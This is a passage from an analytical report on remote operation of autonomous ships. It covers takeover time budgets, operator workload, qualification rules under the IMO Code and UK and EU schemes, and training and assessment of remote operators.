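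A red disc counts down the seconds until the system carries out its proposal. This is probably the best idea in the design, because an operator can't judge whether to look at a second camera without knowing how much time is left. The countdown helps only if the ship can still safely do what follows it. If collision avoidance is outside the ship's ODD, the ship should enter a fallback state when the countdown ends instead of making another turn, since the system has just reported its limits.

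Porathe's paper presents concepts without testing them. He concedes that such a screen depends on the automation interpreting the situation correctly. If the system mistakes a dive boat for an ordinary small craft, even a clear screen will describe the wrong problem, and the operator may lose time by believing it.

A crew can have plenty of warning and still run out of time, as happened on the cruise ship *Viking Sky*. According to Porathe, who wrote before investigators published their final report, the ship lost propulsion in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. Between five and nine that morning, the diesel generators had registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, but each cleared within seconds. More alarms followed from 13:37. Two generators stopped at 13:45, and by 13:58 the ship had no power and was drifting towards the shore.

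The crew had 21 minutes between the first afternoon alarm and the blackout, compared with 150 seconds in the head-on example. Porathe presumes they did not realise that the alarms could lead to a sudden shutdown, which the automation carried out to protect the engines. Sheltered water was only half an hour away, and he would have let the crew defer the shutdown. An alert that reads "generators will stop in eight minutes, defer?" is more useful than "low oil level" because it shows the operator how much time is left.

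Another way to help is to match the ship's behaviour to the operator's state. Porathe suggests *operator readiness levels*, each with a maximum response time. That time might be seconds for an operator watching one ship through a narrow channel, and minutes for one looking after several ships on the open ocean. The longer the response time, the earlier the automation would alert the operator. In the head-on example, a ship whose operator may need three minutes to understand the situation would raise the alert at 2.5 miles or more.

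Porathe wants a schedule that mixes levels over the working day, so that nobody spends a whole shift either bored or under strain. This makes sense, but the level should also change automatically when the operator takes over another ship, since a schedule can't account for that. Otherwise the automation will still require an answer within seconds from someone who is busy elsewhere.

The ship can also give the operator more time. If the autonomous ship in the head-on example slowed from 12 knots to 6 at the moment of the alert, the closing speed would fall to 18 knots and the ships would take 200 seconds to close the mile between them instead of 150. A real ship loses speed gradually, so the gain would be smaller. The cautious manoeuvres that Christensen and colleagues tested in a harbour serve the same purpose. In a trial on the water, the whole sequence worked, from the alert through the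 manoeuvre to an operator taking control with a joystick. Porathe's rule for all such designs is that the automation should never disengage and hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

### One operator and several ships

The economic case for remote operation often depends on one person looking after several ships. MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships that began in 2013, planned for one operator to look after six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters and probably only one during mooring. These numbers did not come from a trial.

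There is little experimental evidence on supervising several vessels at once, but in the simulator operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. Christensen and colleagues, who would like such supervision to work, know of no published demonstration that one person can do it acceptably in realistic conditions. They also note that most centres today assign one operator to each vessel.

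Two ships may need the operator at once, and this becomes more frequent faster than the number of ships grows. Suppose each ship needs a takeover once every 20 hours, at random, and each takeover keeps the operator busy for half an hour. With *n* ships, the number of times per hour that a second ship calls during a takeover is roughly:

n × (n − 1) × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5

| Ships per operator | A second ship calls during a takeover |
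|---|---|
| 2 | Once in 400 hours |
| 3 | Once in 133 hours |
| 6 | Once in 27 hours |

Tripling the fleet from two ships to six makes these clashes fifteen times as frequent. With six ships, an operator on eight-hour watches would face one about every third or fourth watch. Assuming random timing understates the frequency, because ships in the same waters run into the same fog and may share a communications link.

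Even a short overlap with work on another ship can make a takeover too slow. If the operator in the head-on example first needs 40 seconds to finish a turn on another ship, the total rises from 111 to 151 seconds, one second more than the time available.

The usual solution is to pass the second ship to a colleague, but the colleague has to learn the situation from scratch, and the busy operator has no time to brief them. Wróbel and colleagues found that 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective in their most stressful calls, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. A colleague alerted only by an alarm will probably take longer to understand the situation, so a spare operator should follow all the ships in outline instead of waiting in another room.

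IMO addresses this through approval and manning. It cites the addition of a second MASS to a ROC as an example of a change that may reopen the approval (II/6.4.2).

The time budget depends on the number of ships per *operator*, but the example counts ships per centre. If a centre with four ships and four operators sends two operators home at night, the load on the other two doubles, though no ship has been added. This is arguably an operational change, which calls for a review of the ConOps under II/8.2.5, but a company that read only the example could miss it. Adding a second ship with its own operator and desk may change very little.

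Under the manning rules, a ROC that operates several MASS should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each one (II/5.9.4). It should also have a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, which every flag State that issued one of those documents has to approve. If two ships' documents each call for one operator, the plan can settle whether the same person may count for both. Manning decisions should also account for degraded states, fallback states and emergencies (II/5.9.6), so a plan that works only when all the ships are running normally does not meet the provision.

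A workable plan would show, for each combination of ships, who responds if a second ship calls for a takeover and how many seconds that person needs. A limit such as "three ships per operator" is easier to check, but it applies equally to three ships in mid-ocean and three in a harbour entrance.

### When training cannot help

Training can shorten some parts of a takeover. Operators who practise will notice the alert sooner, know where to look and transfer control without searching for the button. Training can't reduce the delay on the communications link or the time a heavy ship takes to slow down or turn.

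If a good course cuts the time an operator needs to understand the situation from 60 seconds to 40, the margin in the head-on example grows from 39 seconds to 59, a useful gain. But the ferry's operator still needs 76 seconds and has only 39. More drills will not close that gap, so a company that buys more simulator time for this purpose is spending money on the wrong part of the problem.

Changes to the design or the staffing do much more:

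| Change to the ferry | Time left for understanding |
|---|---|
| None | 3 s |
| Operator already watching this ferry, hand on the control (noticing 2 s, transfer 3 s) | 18 s |
| Alert at 150 metres instead of 100 | 22 s |
| Speed of 3 knots instead of 5 | 35 s |
| Ferry starts to stop by itself at the alert | The operator does not have to act first |

Slowing the ferry to 3 knots gives the operator more time, because the ferry takes longer to reach the kayak and, with the same braking, stops in 9 seconds instead of 15. Every change has drawbacks, though. At 3 knots the crossing takes two-thirds longer, earlier alerts bring more false ones, and a ferry that stops for every floating branch will annoy its passengers and surprise the crew of the boat behind. A dedicated operator costs a salary. A company can weigh these choices before the ferry enters service, but the operator has to work with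 them when an alert arrives.

The arrangement in the last row is the most convincing for hazards this close. The automation stops the ferry, and the operator decides afterwards whether it was right and when to move on. The operator has minutes for this task, which suits a person, and nobody has to take control within 39 seconds. Both this arrangement and the alert depend on the system detecting the kayak. For hazards that the system may miss, somebody has to watch the picture, and the time budget starts when that person notices something.

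Remote operators should take part in validating the systems "in real-case scenarios" before certification, under II/9.12.2. Validation is the natural time to measure how long takeovers take when operators are tired, interrupted or looking at another ship. If a foreseeable takeover still takes longer than the time available, the company should change the ship, the speed, the route or the number of people rather than record the problem as a training need.

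### Blame for what the operator could not change

After an accident, the time budget matters for deciding who was at fault. If the ferry hits the kayak, the log will show that the alert reached the operator 39 seconds earlier, but not that 36 of those seconds were already taken up. A court or a newspaper may then think that the operator, the last person who could have acted, had plenty of time.

Operators may also fear blame for taking control. Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* considers whether people who face penalties for taking control might hold back from doing so. A company that criticises cautious takeovers in effect lengthens its takeover times, because an operator who has had to explain three needless stops in a week has a reason to wait a few seconds at the fourth alert, and on the ferry there are only three seconds to spare.

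Somebody has to be responsible at all times, and under II/8.7.3 this is the master. The company's safety management should also preserve the master's overriding authority. Other ships, rescuers and coastal States need one person who can decide. If the master's responsibility lapsed whenever time was short, a company could also argue that nobody was in charge just when the ship was in danger.

Both positions can be right, because a master can be responsible for running the ferry safely without being at fault for a particular collision if avoiding it meant doing in 3 seconds what takes 60. Under II/8.7.3, the master should have the means to intervene, and II/8.7.4 adds ample time. A working override meets only the first of these provisions if the master has no time to use it.

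The master's responsibility therefore matters most before the voyage and early in the watch, when there is still time to act on it. A master who sees that the ferry can't stop in time for a kayak can order 3 knots near the rowing club or refuse to sail without a second operator. This works only if the company backs that decision even when it disrupts the timetable. If the company overrules the master, or never shows the master the time budget, more of the fault lies with the company, even if the master is formally responsible.

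Records can make such judgements fairer. Logged data should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of operations, including remote ones (II/9.10.4). For a takeover, that should include when the alert appeared ashore, what the screen showed, how many other ships the operator was responsible for and the latest time at which an order could still have helped. An investigator can then compare the operator's actions with the time available. The company should also keep the time budget it calculated before the accident, even though it may be awkward evidence. If the budget allowed 3 seconds for understanding the situation, the signature on it would show who accepted that risk.

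## Who may hold the job

Suppose three people apply to operate the coastal cargo ship from shore: a captain with twenty years at sea, a young officer with her first certificate, and a technician who has driven survey drones but never kept a watch on a ship. All three could learn the one-mile visibility limit and the steps for taking manual control. Whether the company may employ all three depends on the Code's entry rule and on how the ship's flag State applies it.

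### A minimum that rests on the word "may"

Under IMO's paragraph II/14.2.2, remote operators who count towards a ship's safe manning should be at least as qualified and competent as STCW requires for their tasks. Paragraph II/14.4.2 applies the same standard to remote operators "at any level of responsibility" and also calls for training in remote operations.

Paragraph II/14.1.2, at the start of the same chapter, is much less strict. It states that the flag State's administration "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for the roles in a ROC. The administration could presumably also decide against them, and then it is hard to see what the minimum would be based on.

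The three paragraphs can be reconciled. STCW covers seafarers serving on board seagoing ships, so it does not by itself apply to operators in an office ashore. II/14.1.2 can be read as letting the administration apply STCW to them, and the other two paragraphs as setting the level required. This is the better reading, because II/14.4.2 contains the words "at a minimum". But an administration that wanted a less demanding national scheme could cite the word "may", and because the code is voluntary, it could not prevent this.

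STCW requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. Read literally, this rules out keeping the watch remotely. Paragraph II/14.1.3 of the Code therefore allows an administration to treat a ROC as directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space.

The soft wording was deliberate. According to IMO's report on MSC 111, the committee sent the question of how STCW applies to remote crew to its working group, which reaffirmed both II/14.1.2 and II/14.1.3. The committee noted this and adopted the Code. One delegation had argued that there was still too little experience of ROCs to decide whether they can count as part of the bridge, and that the experience-building phase should settle the question. It also wanted the two paragraphs to leave existing mandatory requirements unchanged, while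 accepting that people may interpret them differently.

A flag State that treats an office as part of the bridge is relying on the Code, which is voluntary, to interpret STCW, a binding treaty. Other countries might not accept this interpretation, so a company whose ships visit several of them should get its flag State's decision in writing.

### A level or a certificate

Under the Code, onboard crew should be "qualified as required by" STCW, which means holding the certificate. Remote operators, by contrast, need a level not less than STCW's, so an administration could accept another qualification that it judges equal.

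How much this widens eligibility depends on what "level" includes. The holder of an STCW certificate has passed tests of competence and served at sea. To take charge of a navigational watch on a ship of 500 gross tonnage or more, a candidate needs at least 12 months of approved seagoing service within an approved training programme, or 36 months without one. The master of a ship of 3,000 gross tonnage or more needs another 36 months as a watch officer, or 24 if at least 12 of them were as chief mate.

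The Code does not define "level." If the word means only competence, the drone technician could qualify by passing the same tests as the young officer, but if it includes sea service, he has to go to sea first. II/14.5.1 lets an administration count remote work as seagoing service when an operator renews a certificate, so an officer can keep one without returning to sea. The Code offers no way to earn a first certificate ashore.

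The level also has to match the work. Someone who keeps a navigational watch from the ROC needs a deck officer's qualification, and someone who tends the engines needs an engineer's. Under II/14.2.2, operators should not receive a task that they can't do safely and effectively from the ROC, or that the administration wants done on board. These limits apply whatever certificate the operator holds. Operators also need to know the common working language and English for safety communications, because SOLAS's rules on both extend to the ROC.

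### The UK's rule and its pilot scheme

The UK already has a rule on who may remotely operate small uncrewed vessels and is testing a fuller one. The current rule is in *MGN 703* (2024), a guidance note from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the UK's maritime regulator. It covers vessels with nobody on board that are certified under the Workboat Code, the UK's safety code for small working vessels. Under that code, remote operators must meet the training and certification requirements for crewed vessels. A person who steers a survey boat from a mobile control centre on the quay therefore needs the same certificate as they would on board.

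Before keeping a watch, the operator must also complete training in remote operations, maritime cyber security and radio, and learn the company's procedures, the ROC and the vessel. The owner should identify and correct any gaps in the operator's underlying knowledge, skills and experience. This is sensible because two people with the same certificate may have done very different work.

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency published a fuller scheme, the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework*, in June 2025. The scheme is voluntary, and MGN 703 continues to apply unchanged during the pilot. It adds a Certificate of Proficiency in remote operation to the operator's sea certificate. The agency says in its *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) that it may later make this certificate a legal requirement.

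The scheme has two levels, operational and management. An operational-level operator may take charge of a navigational watch, but only a management-level operator can be master. Candidates can enter with an STCW certificate for the level concerned, a certificate under the Workboat Code, or a fishing vessel deck officer's certificate. To enter at the management level, a fishing officer must also have converted to an STCW master's certificate for ships under 200 gross tonnage.

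A qualified officer can earn a certificate to command a vessel remotely in as few as 25 working days, assuming eight-hour days. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) requires a course of at least 40 hours at each level. Between the courses, the operator must keep watches in a ROC for at least 120 hours over at least 15 days and complete a record book of tasks. Nearly all of the operator's experience therefore has to come from earning the sea certificate.

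The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) compares this arrangement with dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a ship in place with its thrusters. An officer who operates such a system has an extra certificate but is still the master or watch officer. Likewise, the remote operator's rank comes from the sea certificate, and the new certificate adds a skill.

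The comparison also shows a weakness in the Certificate of Proficiency, which does not limit the size of vessel its holder may operate. The pilot covers uncrewed vessels of less than 24 metres in load line length and under 500 gross tonnage, but only the holder's sea certificate limits the size of vessel they may operate. An officer with an unlimited sea certificate could train on a ten-metre survey boat that turns within seconds, then use the same Certificate of Proficiency to stand watch over a ship that takes half a minute to respond. The required training on each specific vessel is the only protection against this, so the company should not treat it as a formality.

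The Maritime and Coastguard Agency says that restrictions on area and vessel in a sea certificate "shall be extended for Remote Operators". "Extended" almost certainly means that the restrictions also apply to remote work, because otherwise an officer limited to coastal waters could take a vessel across an ocean by operating it remotely.

The pilot also has no role for engineers, although an operator can ask one for help during a watch, and it excludes the smallest craft. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1 Remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs)* (2026) explains an exemption that lets eligible vessels from 2.5 to under 4.5 metres long operate without a certificate from the agency, subject to conditions.

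Training courses already exist, and Marine Link's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026) reports that the agency assessed one at the University of Plymouth's Marine Station and recognised it against MGN 703. The recognition covers only the Plymouth course, so employers should check where a certificate holder trained as well as which company provided the training.

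### A longer route for larger ships

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), an EU body, commissioned a study of the same question for larger ships. In *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) listed the tasks needed to run a coastal container feeder, a ferry and a bulk carrier from shore. They compared those tasks with STCW's competence tables and discussed the results with experts. They present their proposals, which have no legal force, as a starting point for discussion.

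The European Maritime Safety Agency's *CMOROC Appendix E* covers more kinds of operator than the UK pilot. It has competence tables for navigators and engineers, each at two levels, and for a system administrator, who looks after the computers and networks. The tables are for ships of 30 metres or more, with or without a crew.

Navigators and engineers would need an STCW certificate at the level of their job. The basic programme lasts 15 weeks plus 15 weeks of in-service training, and the advanced one lasts 15 weeks plus 8 in service. Together they take 53 weeks, about ten times the UK minimum of 25 working days. Part of the difference is due to the ships, since a bulk carrier has cargo, ballast and large engines that a survey boat lacks. But the two schemes can't both be right about how much an experienced officer still has to learn, and neither figure is based on measuring how long people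 take to become competent.

| | IMO Code | MGN 703 | UK pilot framework | EMSA's study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Voluntary | Guidance on an existing UK code | Voluntary pilot | Proposal |
| Vessels | Cargo ships, whatever their mode of operation | Small uncrewed working vessels | Uncrewed, under 24 m load line length and 500 gross tonnage | 30 m or more, with or without crew |
| Entry qualification | Level not less than STCW | Same certificate as on board | STCW, workboat or fishing certificate | STCW certificate, with some flexibility for system administrators |
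| Sea time | Unclear whether "level" includes it | Whatever the sea certificate required | Whatever the sea certificate required | Whatever the STCW certificate required |
| Additional training | Remote operations, ship and ROC; no minimum length | Remote operations, radio, cyber security, company, ROC and vessel; no minimum length | 40 hours for a watch; another 120 hours of watches and 40 of training for command | 30 weeks for the basic level, 23 more for the advanced |
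| Knowing the limits | Understand the ROC's and ship's systems | Explain the limits of automated navigation | Explain limits and recognise when to intervene | Advanced level: understand the limits of all systems |
| Takeover | Able and prepared to take over at all times | Explain the duty to intervene; demonstrate transfers of control | Give and take control; management level: act when automation exceeds safe limits | Basic level: intervene; advanced level: direct control "under all conditions" |

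The classification society DNV also has a standard for the competence of remote operators, DNV-ST-0324, and the trade body Maritime UK publishes a code of practice for the industry. A customer can make compliance with either a condition of a contract, but neither replaces a certificate that the flag State requires.

The bottom two rows of the table matter most for knowing the operating limits and taking manual control. In the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, operators at the operational level learn to steer and to transfer control, but item 1.08, on the duty to intervene, requires them only to explain the system's limits and recognise when to step in. The requirement to *act* when automation has exceeded safe limits is item 8.03 in the management table, which is separate from item 8.03 in the operational table, on steering modes. Similarly, in EMSA's study, operators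 with basic training can intervene, while direct control of a single ship in all conditions is an objective of the advanced course.

This division suits a bridge, where the watch officer can call the captain. Ashore, the person on watch at night may be at the operational level and may have less than a minute to respond. MGN 703 requires the master to be at a ROC and readily available to take control, but in the harbour example the ferry's operator had 3 seconds to understand the situation, too little time to call anyone. Anyone who watches a vessel alone should therefore meet the management-level standard for takeover, whatever their rank.

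### When the ship, the operator and the sea belong to different countries

A remote operator can work in one country while controlling a ship that is registered in a second and sailing in the waters of a third. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) describes a simpler case. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel with a Norwegian certificate, came to UK waters to inspect offshore installations, and the two countries' authorities had to work out a regulatory route for it.

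Countries already have procedures for recognising each other's STCW certificates, but they have no such history with certificates in remote operation. A company that works abroad therefore has a practical reason to hire operators with STCW certificates, even if its own flag State would accept something else. MGN 703 tells owners to check local qualification requirements with the coastal State before operating outside UK waters. Owners would do well to ask about the operators as early as they ask about the ship, because replacing an operator whose certificate another country rejects could take months.

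### Whether an operator needs to have been to sea

All the schemes in the table start from the standards for seafarers, so qualifying is easy for the captain and the young officer but not for the technician. The main dispute about the job is whether this is justified.

Jung and colleagues make the most detailed case that an STCW certificate should be a prerequisite. They found that operators need almost everything in STCW's tables for deck and engineer officers. The exceptions are navigation by the stars, steam and gas turbines, medical and personal safety skills when nobody is on board, and perhaps magnetic compasses.

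The conclusion goes further than the finding. The study compared tasks with competences and did not test operators who had learned in different ways. It shows that operators need to know what officers know, but not that they have to learn it at sea. The study also makes an exception, based on talks with experts, for system administrators, who need not have qualified first as a ship's electro-technical officer.

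How much someone could learn ashore depends on the competence. In this table, the middle column follows Jung and colleagues, while the last column is a rough judgement that nobody has tested:

| Competence | Needed by remote operators? | Could someone learn it ashore? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations | Essential | Mostly, since a simulator can produce hundreds of encounters |
| Radar and electronic charts | Essential | Yes, and officers already train on simulators |
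| Manoeuvring | The basics are important, and more at management level | Partly, if the simulator behaves like the ship |
| Cargo and stability | The fundamentals are important | The theory, but less easily how badly stowed cargo looks and behaves |
| Emergencies | Basic knowledge is fundamental | Procedures yes, their first real use no |
| Navigation by the stars | No | Not relevant |

The best argument for sea experience is that practical ship sense helps most with limits that no such table lists. A simulator contains only the situations somebody thought to include, and the dive boat might not be among them. An officer who has spent nights among fishing boats may see a few weak lights low on the water and suspect nets, while someone trained only ashore might see a clear path between the lights.

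On the other hand, a ROC is more like a simulator than a bridge, because the operator sees the ship through screens and does not feel it move. In a simulator, an instructor can also give a trainee twenty takeovers in fog in a week, each with a different fault, while an officer at sea might go a year without one. And holding a sea certificate does not mean that someone understands a particular automated system, as the *Aratere* accident showed.

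#### What the evidence can support

The most direct comparison is the simulator experiment by Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, in which neither gamers nor navigators did better. This result supports the technician's case, but only a little. With 32 people split evenly, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which means the average navigator would have to outperform roughly 84% of the gamers. A smaller advantage could still prevent accidents over thousands of watches.

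The task also favoured people who react well to events on a screen. It did not include planning a voyage around bad weather, agreeing by radio how to pass another ship, or deciding not to sail.

The survey by Wróbel and colleagues found almost no link between experience and estimated takeover time, but everyone who answered it was a master mariner. The result suggests that going from ten years at sea to twenty makes little difference. It can't show whether the first year matters, so it doesn't support the case for the technician.

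Other research has the same gap. The 34 people in the display experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues were all navigators, so the experiment did not test whether a transparent display would help someone who has never kept a watch. A company that hires such people should not assume the results apply to them.

#### Where future operators would come from

Those who value sea experience in remote operators have to consider where it will come from if fewer ships carry crews. Current seafarers may also need other work. According to IMO, the Cook Islands delegation asked at MSC 111 how the organisation would ensure a just transition to other work for the many seafarers affected, particularly those from developing countries. Reserving remote jobs for certificated seafarers would help some of them, but employers in Singapore or Southampton would not necessarily hire captains from Manila.

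Both worries can be right at different times. In an invented fleet of 100 ships, each crewed ship employs six navigating officers, counting those on leave, and trains one new officer every two years. Each ship run from ashore needs five operators and trains nobody at sea. Everyone works for 15 years and then retires.

| Ships run from ashore | New officers trained each year | Officers and operators to replace each year |
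|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 39 |
| 30 | 35 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 37 |

If more than about 23 ships are converted, the fleet trains fewer people than it needs. At first there would be too many seafarers, because converting 30 ships frees 180 officers for 150 jobs ashore. The shortage would appear years later, when those officers retire and the ships that would have trained their successors have no cabins for cadets.

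Most ships still have crews, so the supply argument is a reason to prepare another way into the job, but not yet a reason to lower the entry standard. The argument would become more urgent in a country, or a sector such as offshore survey, that moved jobs ashore faster than the rest.

#### Finding out

Under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's training rules for the UK pilot, a person with no sea certificate may attend a course as an observer but must not take any assessment. Observers attend the same lessons as the officers, but there is no record of whether they could have passed. The rules therefore prevent the pilot from testing whether people without sea experience can do the job, though it would be a good place to do so.

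Training providers could produce useful evidence by letting observers take the assessments without receiving a certificate, and by reporting the results separately for knowledge of limits and for manual control. If observers did as well as officers on control but worse on limits, for instance, a longer course on limits might be enough. If they failed mainly when something unexpected happened, the case for sea time would be much stronger.

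The organisations that would need to agree on such a trial already work together. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MCA Remote Operator Training and Certification* (2025) lists the seafarers' union Nautilus, the professional body The Nautical Institute, and vessel operators such as Ocean Infinity and Fugro among the participants in its working group. They may not agree about sea experience, but the agency reviews the pilot every year, which gives them a regular chance to raise it.

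Evidence from working centres would be more convincing than course results. Several delegations at MSC 111 wanted the experience-building phase to examine operators' competence and training. Japan also told the committee about trials with four vessels and two ROCs. If reports from such trials included each operator's background and every takeover, IMO could compare seafarers with others before it writes mandatory standards. But few centres employ anyone except seafarers, so flag States will have to approve some operators from other backgrounds, under close supervision, to make the comparison possible.

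#### A first job ashore

In the meantime, the technician need not be excluded completely. STCW has a level below the officers, for ratings who form part of a navigational watch. They need either six months of training and experience at sea or special training that includes at least two months at sea. Neither the UK pilot nor EMSA's study has a matching role in the ROC, although the Code's phrase "at any level of responsibility" would permit one.

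Such a person could keep a lookout on the screens, count the traffic against the limit and repeat orders aloud while an officer holds control. The officer would have a second person watching, which helped in the Dover Strait simulator, and the newcomer would gain hundreds of hours of watching real traffic. A company could even employ someone with no sea time to watch and report, because under the Code only someone who *operates* a function is a remote operator. That person could not count as one of the qualified operators in the ship's safe manning document, and the company would have to keep the controls at their desk locked.

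## Training, testing and keeping up both abilities

A certificate shows that an operator has passed a course, but it is evidence that they would notice fog closing in on a particular ship and take control in time only if the course tested this. Under II/14.4.2 of the IMO Code, remote operators should demonstrate that they can perform their functions, and their training should include a demonstration of "knowledge, understanding, proficiency and experience, along with its evaluation". The Code sets no method or pass mark, so an assessor has to use an existing test or write one.

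### What the published schemes test

The operational table of the UK's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* has 98 items. For each one, the assessor may accept evidence from "one or more" of the same four sources: an approved training programme, approved simulator training, approved practical training or an examination. Read literally, the table allows a candidate to demonstrate berthing, which is part of item 8.06, by examination alone, although whoever approves the course would presumably object.

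The criteria have a similar weakness. In eight items the candidate operates the controls, for example to transfer control, change the steering mode or put the vessel into a safe state. In seven of these, the assessor checks whether the candidate followed the procedure. In the other, item 8.06, the vessel has to pass others "at a safe distance". No item gives a time or distance in figures, so a candidate who took four minutes to complete a takeover would pass if every step was correct. For the manual override (item 9.11), the candidate only has to give an explanation.

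The table does not mention the ODD. The closest item is 1.08, under which the candidate explains the "capabilities and limitations" of an automated system. A candidate could do that from general knowledge, such as that cameras work poorly in fog, without knowing any figures for the ship. This is reasonable for a certificate that covers many vessels, but it means the company has to test whether operators know the limits of its own ship.

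The European Maritime Safety Agency's table for navigators at the operational level does not name the ODD either, and it has no column for methods or criteria. It does give each competence a level that roughly matches its verb, with 2 for explaining, 3 for applying or operating, and 4 for analysing or monitoring. These levels resemble Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning goals from remembering facts to creating something new.

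On this scale, explaining the limits of automation is level 2, while taking over manual control "in all situations" is level 4. The navigator has to be good at taking over but only has to describe the conditions that call for it. Level 2 seems too low for knowledge that an operator has to apply alone at night. The agency's list of roles also describes this navigator's capability as "monitoring" and reserves direct control for the senior navigator. A company that planned its training from that list would leave out most of the takeover practice that the competence table calls for.

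#### Counting the items

The table below counts the items in each scheme that deal with each ability, as a simple measure of how much attention the ability gets. An item is about limits if the operator has to know where a system, sensor, display or link stops being reliable, or recognise that it has done so. An item is about takeover if the operator has to intervene, transfer or use direct control, stop the ship, or put it into or out of a fallback state. The count excludes items that deal only with equipment failures.

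| | UK operational table | European navigator table |
|---|---|---|
| Items in total | 98 | 99, after removing four repeats |
| On limits | 20 | 7 |
| On takeover | 11 | 10 |
| Depth required | Shown only by the verb | Level 2, 3 or 4 |
| Method of assessment | Any one of four | None |
| Names the ODD | No | No |

The UK items on operating limits are 1.08, 1.12, 1.13, 2.03, 2.04, 2.07, 2.11, 2.15, 4.02, 4.04, 4.09, 4.10, 4.11, 6.04, 7.01, 7.05, 8.01, 8.02, 8.03 and 9.06. The items on takeover are 1.08, 3.03, 3.04, 8.03 to 8.06, 9.03, 9.08, 9.10 and 9.11. Items 1.08 and 8.03 count towards both. Another reader would probably classify a few items differently, but not enough to change the overall result.

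The UK table covers many limits, but only item 1.08 is about the limits of an automated function as such. Eight of the 20 items concern the communications link, and another eight concern sensors, displays and the operator's own awareness of the situation. The coastal cargo ship's rule that collision avoidance needs a mile of visibility would come under item 1.08.

Counting the items does not show how much weight each one gets. An examiner could spend an hour on 1.08 and a minute on each of the others, but neither scheme requires this.

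### Sixty navigators and a drifting compass

The most useful evidence on teaching people to notice a limit comes from a simulator study of an ordinary ship's bridge. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), researchers at Newcastle University put 60 navigators through a 30-minute watch. Half were qualified officers, and half were cadets with at least a year at sea.

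Before the watch, each navigator saw one of two five-minute videos. The behavioural video covered situational awareness, complacency and the tendency to believe a machine over other evidence. The technical video covered autopilots, electronic charts and radar, and how they might develop for autonomous ships. The navigators then kept watch with the autopilot on and had a workbook of routine paperwork to fill in. Alarms sounded every five minutes.

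After 12 and a half minutes, the gyrocompass that the autopilot was following began to drift. The ship turned to port by one degree a minute, but the heading display still read 270°. A second compass on the bridge showed the true heading. An alarm for leaving the planned track went off 12 and a half minutes after the fault began, and the exercise ended five minutes later.

Only 18 of the 60 navigators noticed the fault, and just nine of them did so before the alarm. The video made a large difference: 15 of the 30 who had seen the behavioural one noticed, compared with three of the 30 who had seen the technical one. The paper's percentages are consistent with this breakdown, if two of its group labels have been swapped:

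| Group of 15 | Noticed the fault |
|---|---|
| Officers, behavioural video | 10 |
| Cadets, behavioural video | 5 |
| Officers, technical video | 3 |
| Cadets, technical video | 0 |

Experience also helped, but cadets who had just watched a film about complacency did at least as well as officers who had not. Participants also had to act on what they noticed. Eight switched the autopilot to the working compass, and three completed every step of the correct response.

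The researchers conclude that future training should focus less on knowledge of systems and more on behaviour, but this goes further than their experiment supports. The technical video explained how equipment might be adapted for autonomous ships, which wouldn't help an operator deal with a drifting compass. Five minutes on how to compare two compasses might have worked better than either video. There was also no group without a video, so the results can't show whether the technical one helped or did harm.

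The behavioural film may have worked partly as a hint, because people who have just heard about misplaced trust in automation are likely to suspect a trick. Nobody retested the navigators a month later. A sensible course would include the behavioural material, since it is cheap and may help a great deal, and repeat it often, since the effect may not last.

After the watch, the navigators answered questions about their ship's speed and heading, the traffic, the alarms and any faults. Those who had noticed the fault scored slightly worse than those who had missed it, though the difference was not statistically significant. For assessors, a quiz about the situation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether a candidate notices the fault.

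### What the simulator has to reproduce

Simulators suit this job better than most seagoing jobs because a remote operator's real workplace also consists of screens. But a simulator only trains the right habits if it behaves like the ship and its communications link. If the ship's override button must be held down for five seconds, as on the ferry *Aratere*, but the simulator's works at the first press, the operator practises the wrong way to take control.

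Zhang and colleagues recommend simulators that include the ship's real hardware or detailed models of it. These simulators are considerably better for teaching operators the system's limits. If an instructor programs a simulated collision avoidance system to fail at one mile, trainees learn only the documented limit. The real software might start to miss small boats at 1.2 miles, and trainees using it would see this happen.

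*Bridge simulator as a training platform for future remotely controlled MASS navigators* compares three ways of controlling a vessel remotely. A laptop used within sight of the vessel worked very well for precise manoeuvres such as berthing. Control from the simulator instructor's station used a digital twin, a computer model linked to the real vessel. This connection was more reliable, but the operator had no direct view. The full bridge simulator gave navigators all their usual equipment, but problems of scale remained.

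Berthing was thus easiest in the setup least like a ROC. A trainee who has berthed a survey boat ten times from the quay with a laptop knows how the boat handles but has not learned to judge a gap through a camera. UK item 8.06 covers manoeuvring both within and beyond visual line of sight, and an assessor should insist on seeing both.

Nobody yet knows how well any of this carries over to the routine operation of real ships. The experiments with the Newcastle navigators and with the gamers and navigators tested by Veitch and colleagues took place in simulators, and none of the participants went on to operate a real ship.

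### A sample assessment

The following test is for the coastal cargo ship, and all the figures are illustrative. It has a spoken part and four simulator runs at the operator's normal control station. Each run lasts 30 to 40 minutes, most of which are uneventful. The order of the runs varies between candidates.

| Part | What the candidate faces | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken test | Ten questions on this ship's limits | Every answer right where the operator would have to act at once; the rest may be looked up |
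| Silent breach | In a busy fairway, fog cuts visibility from 2 miles to 0.6, but the sensor sticks at 1.5 and no alert sounds | Notices within 3 minutes of visibility passing 1 mile, takes over, and keeps at least 0.3 miles from a crossing trawler |
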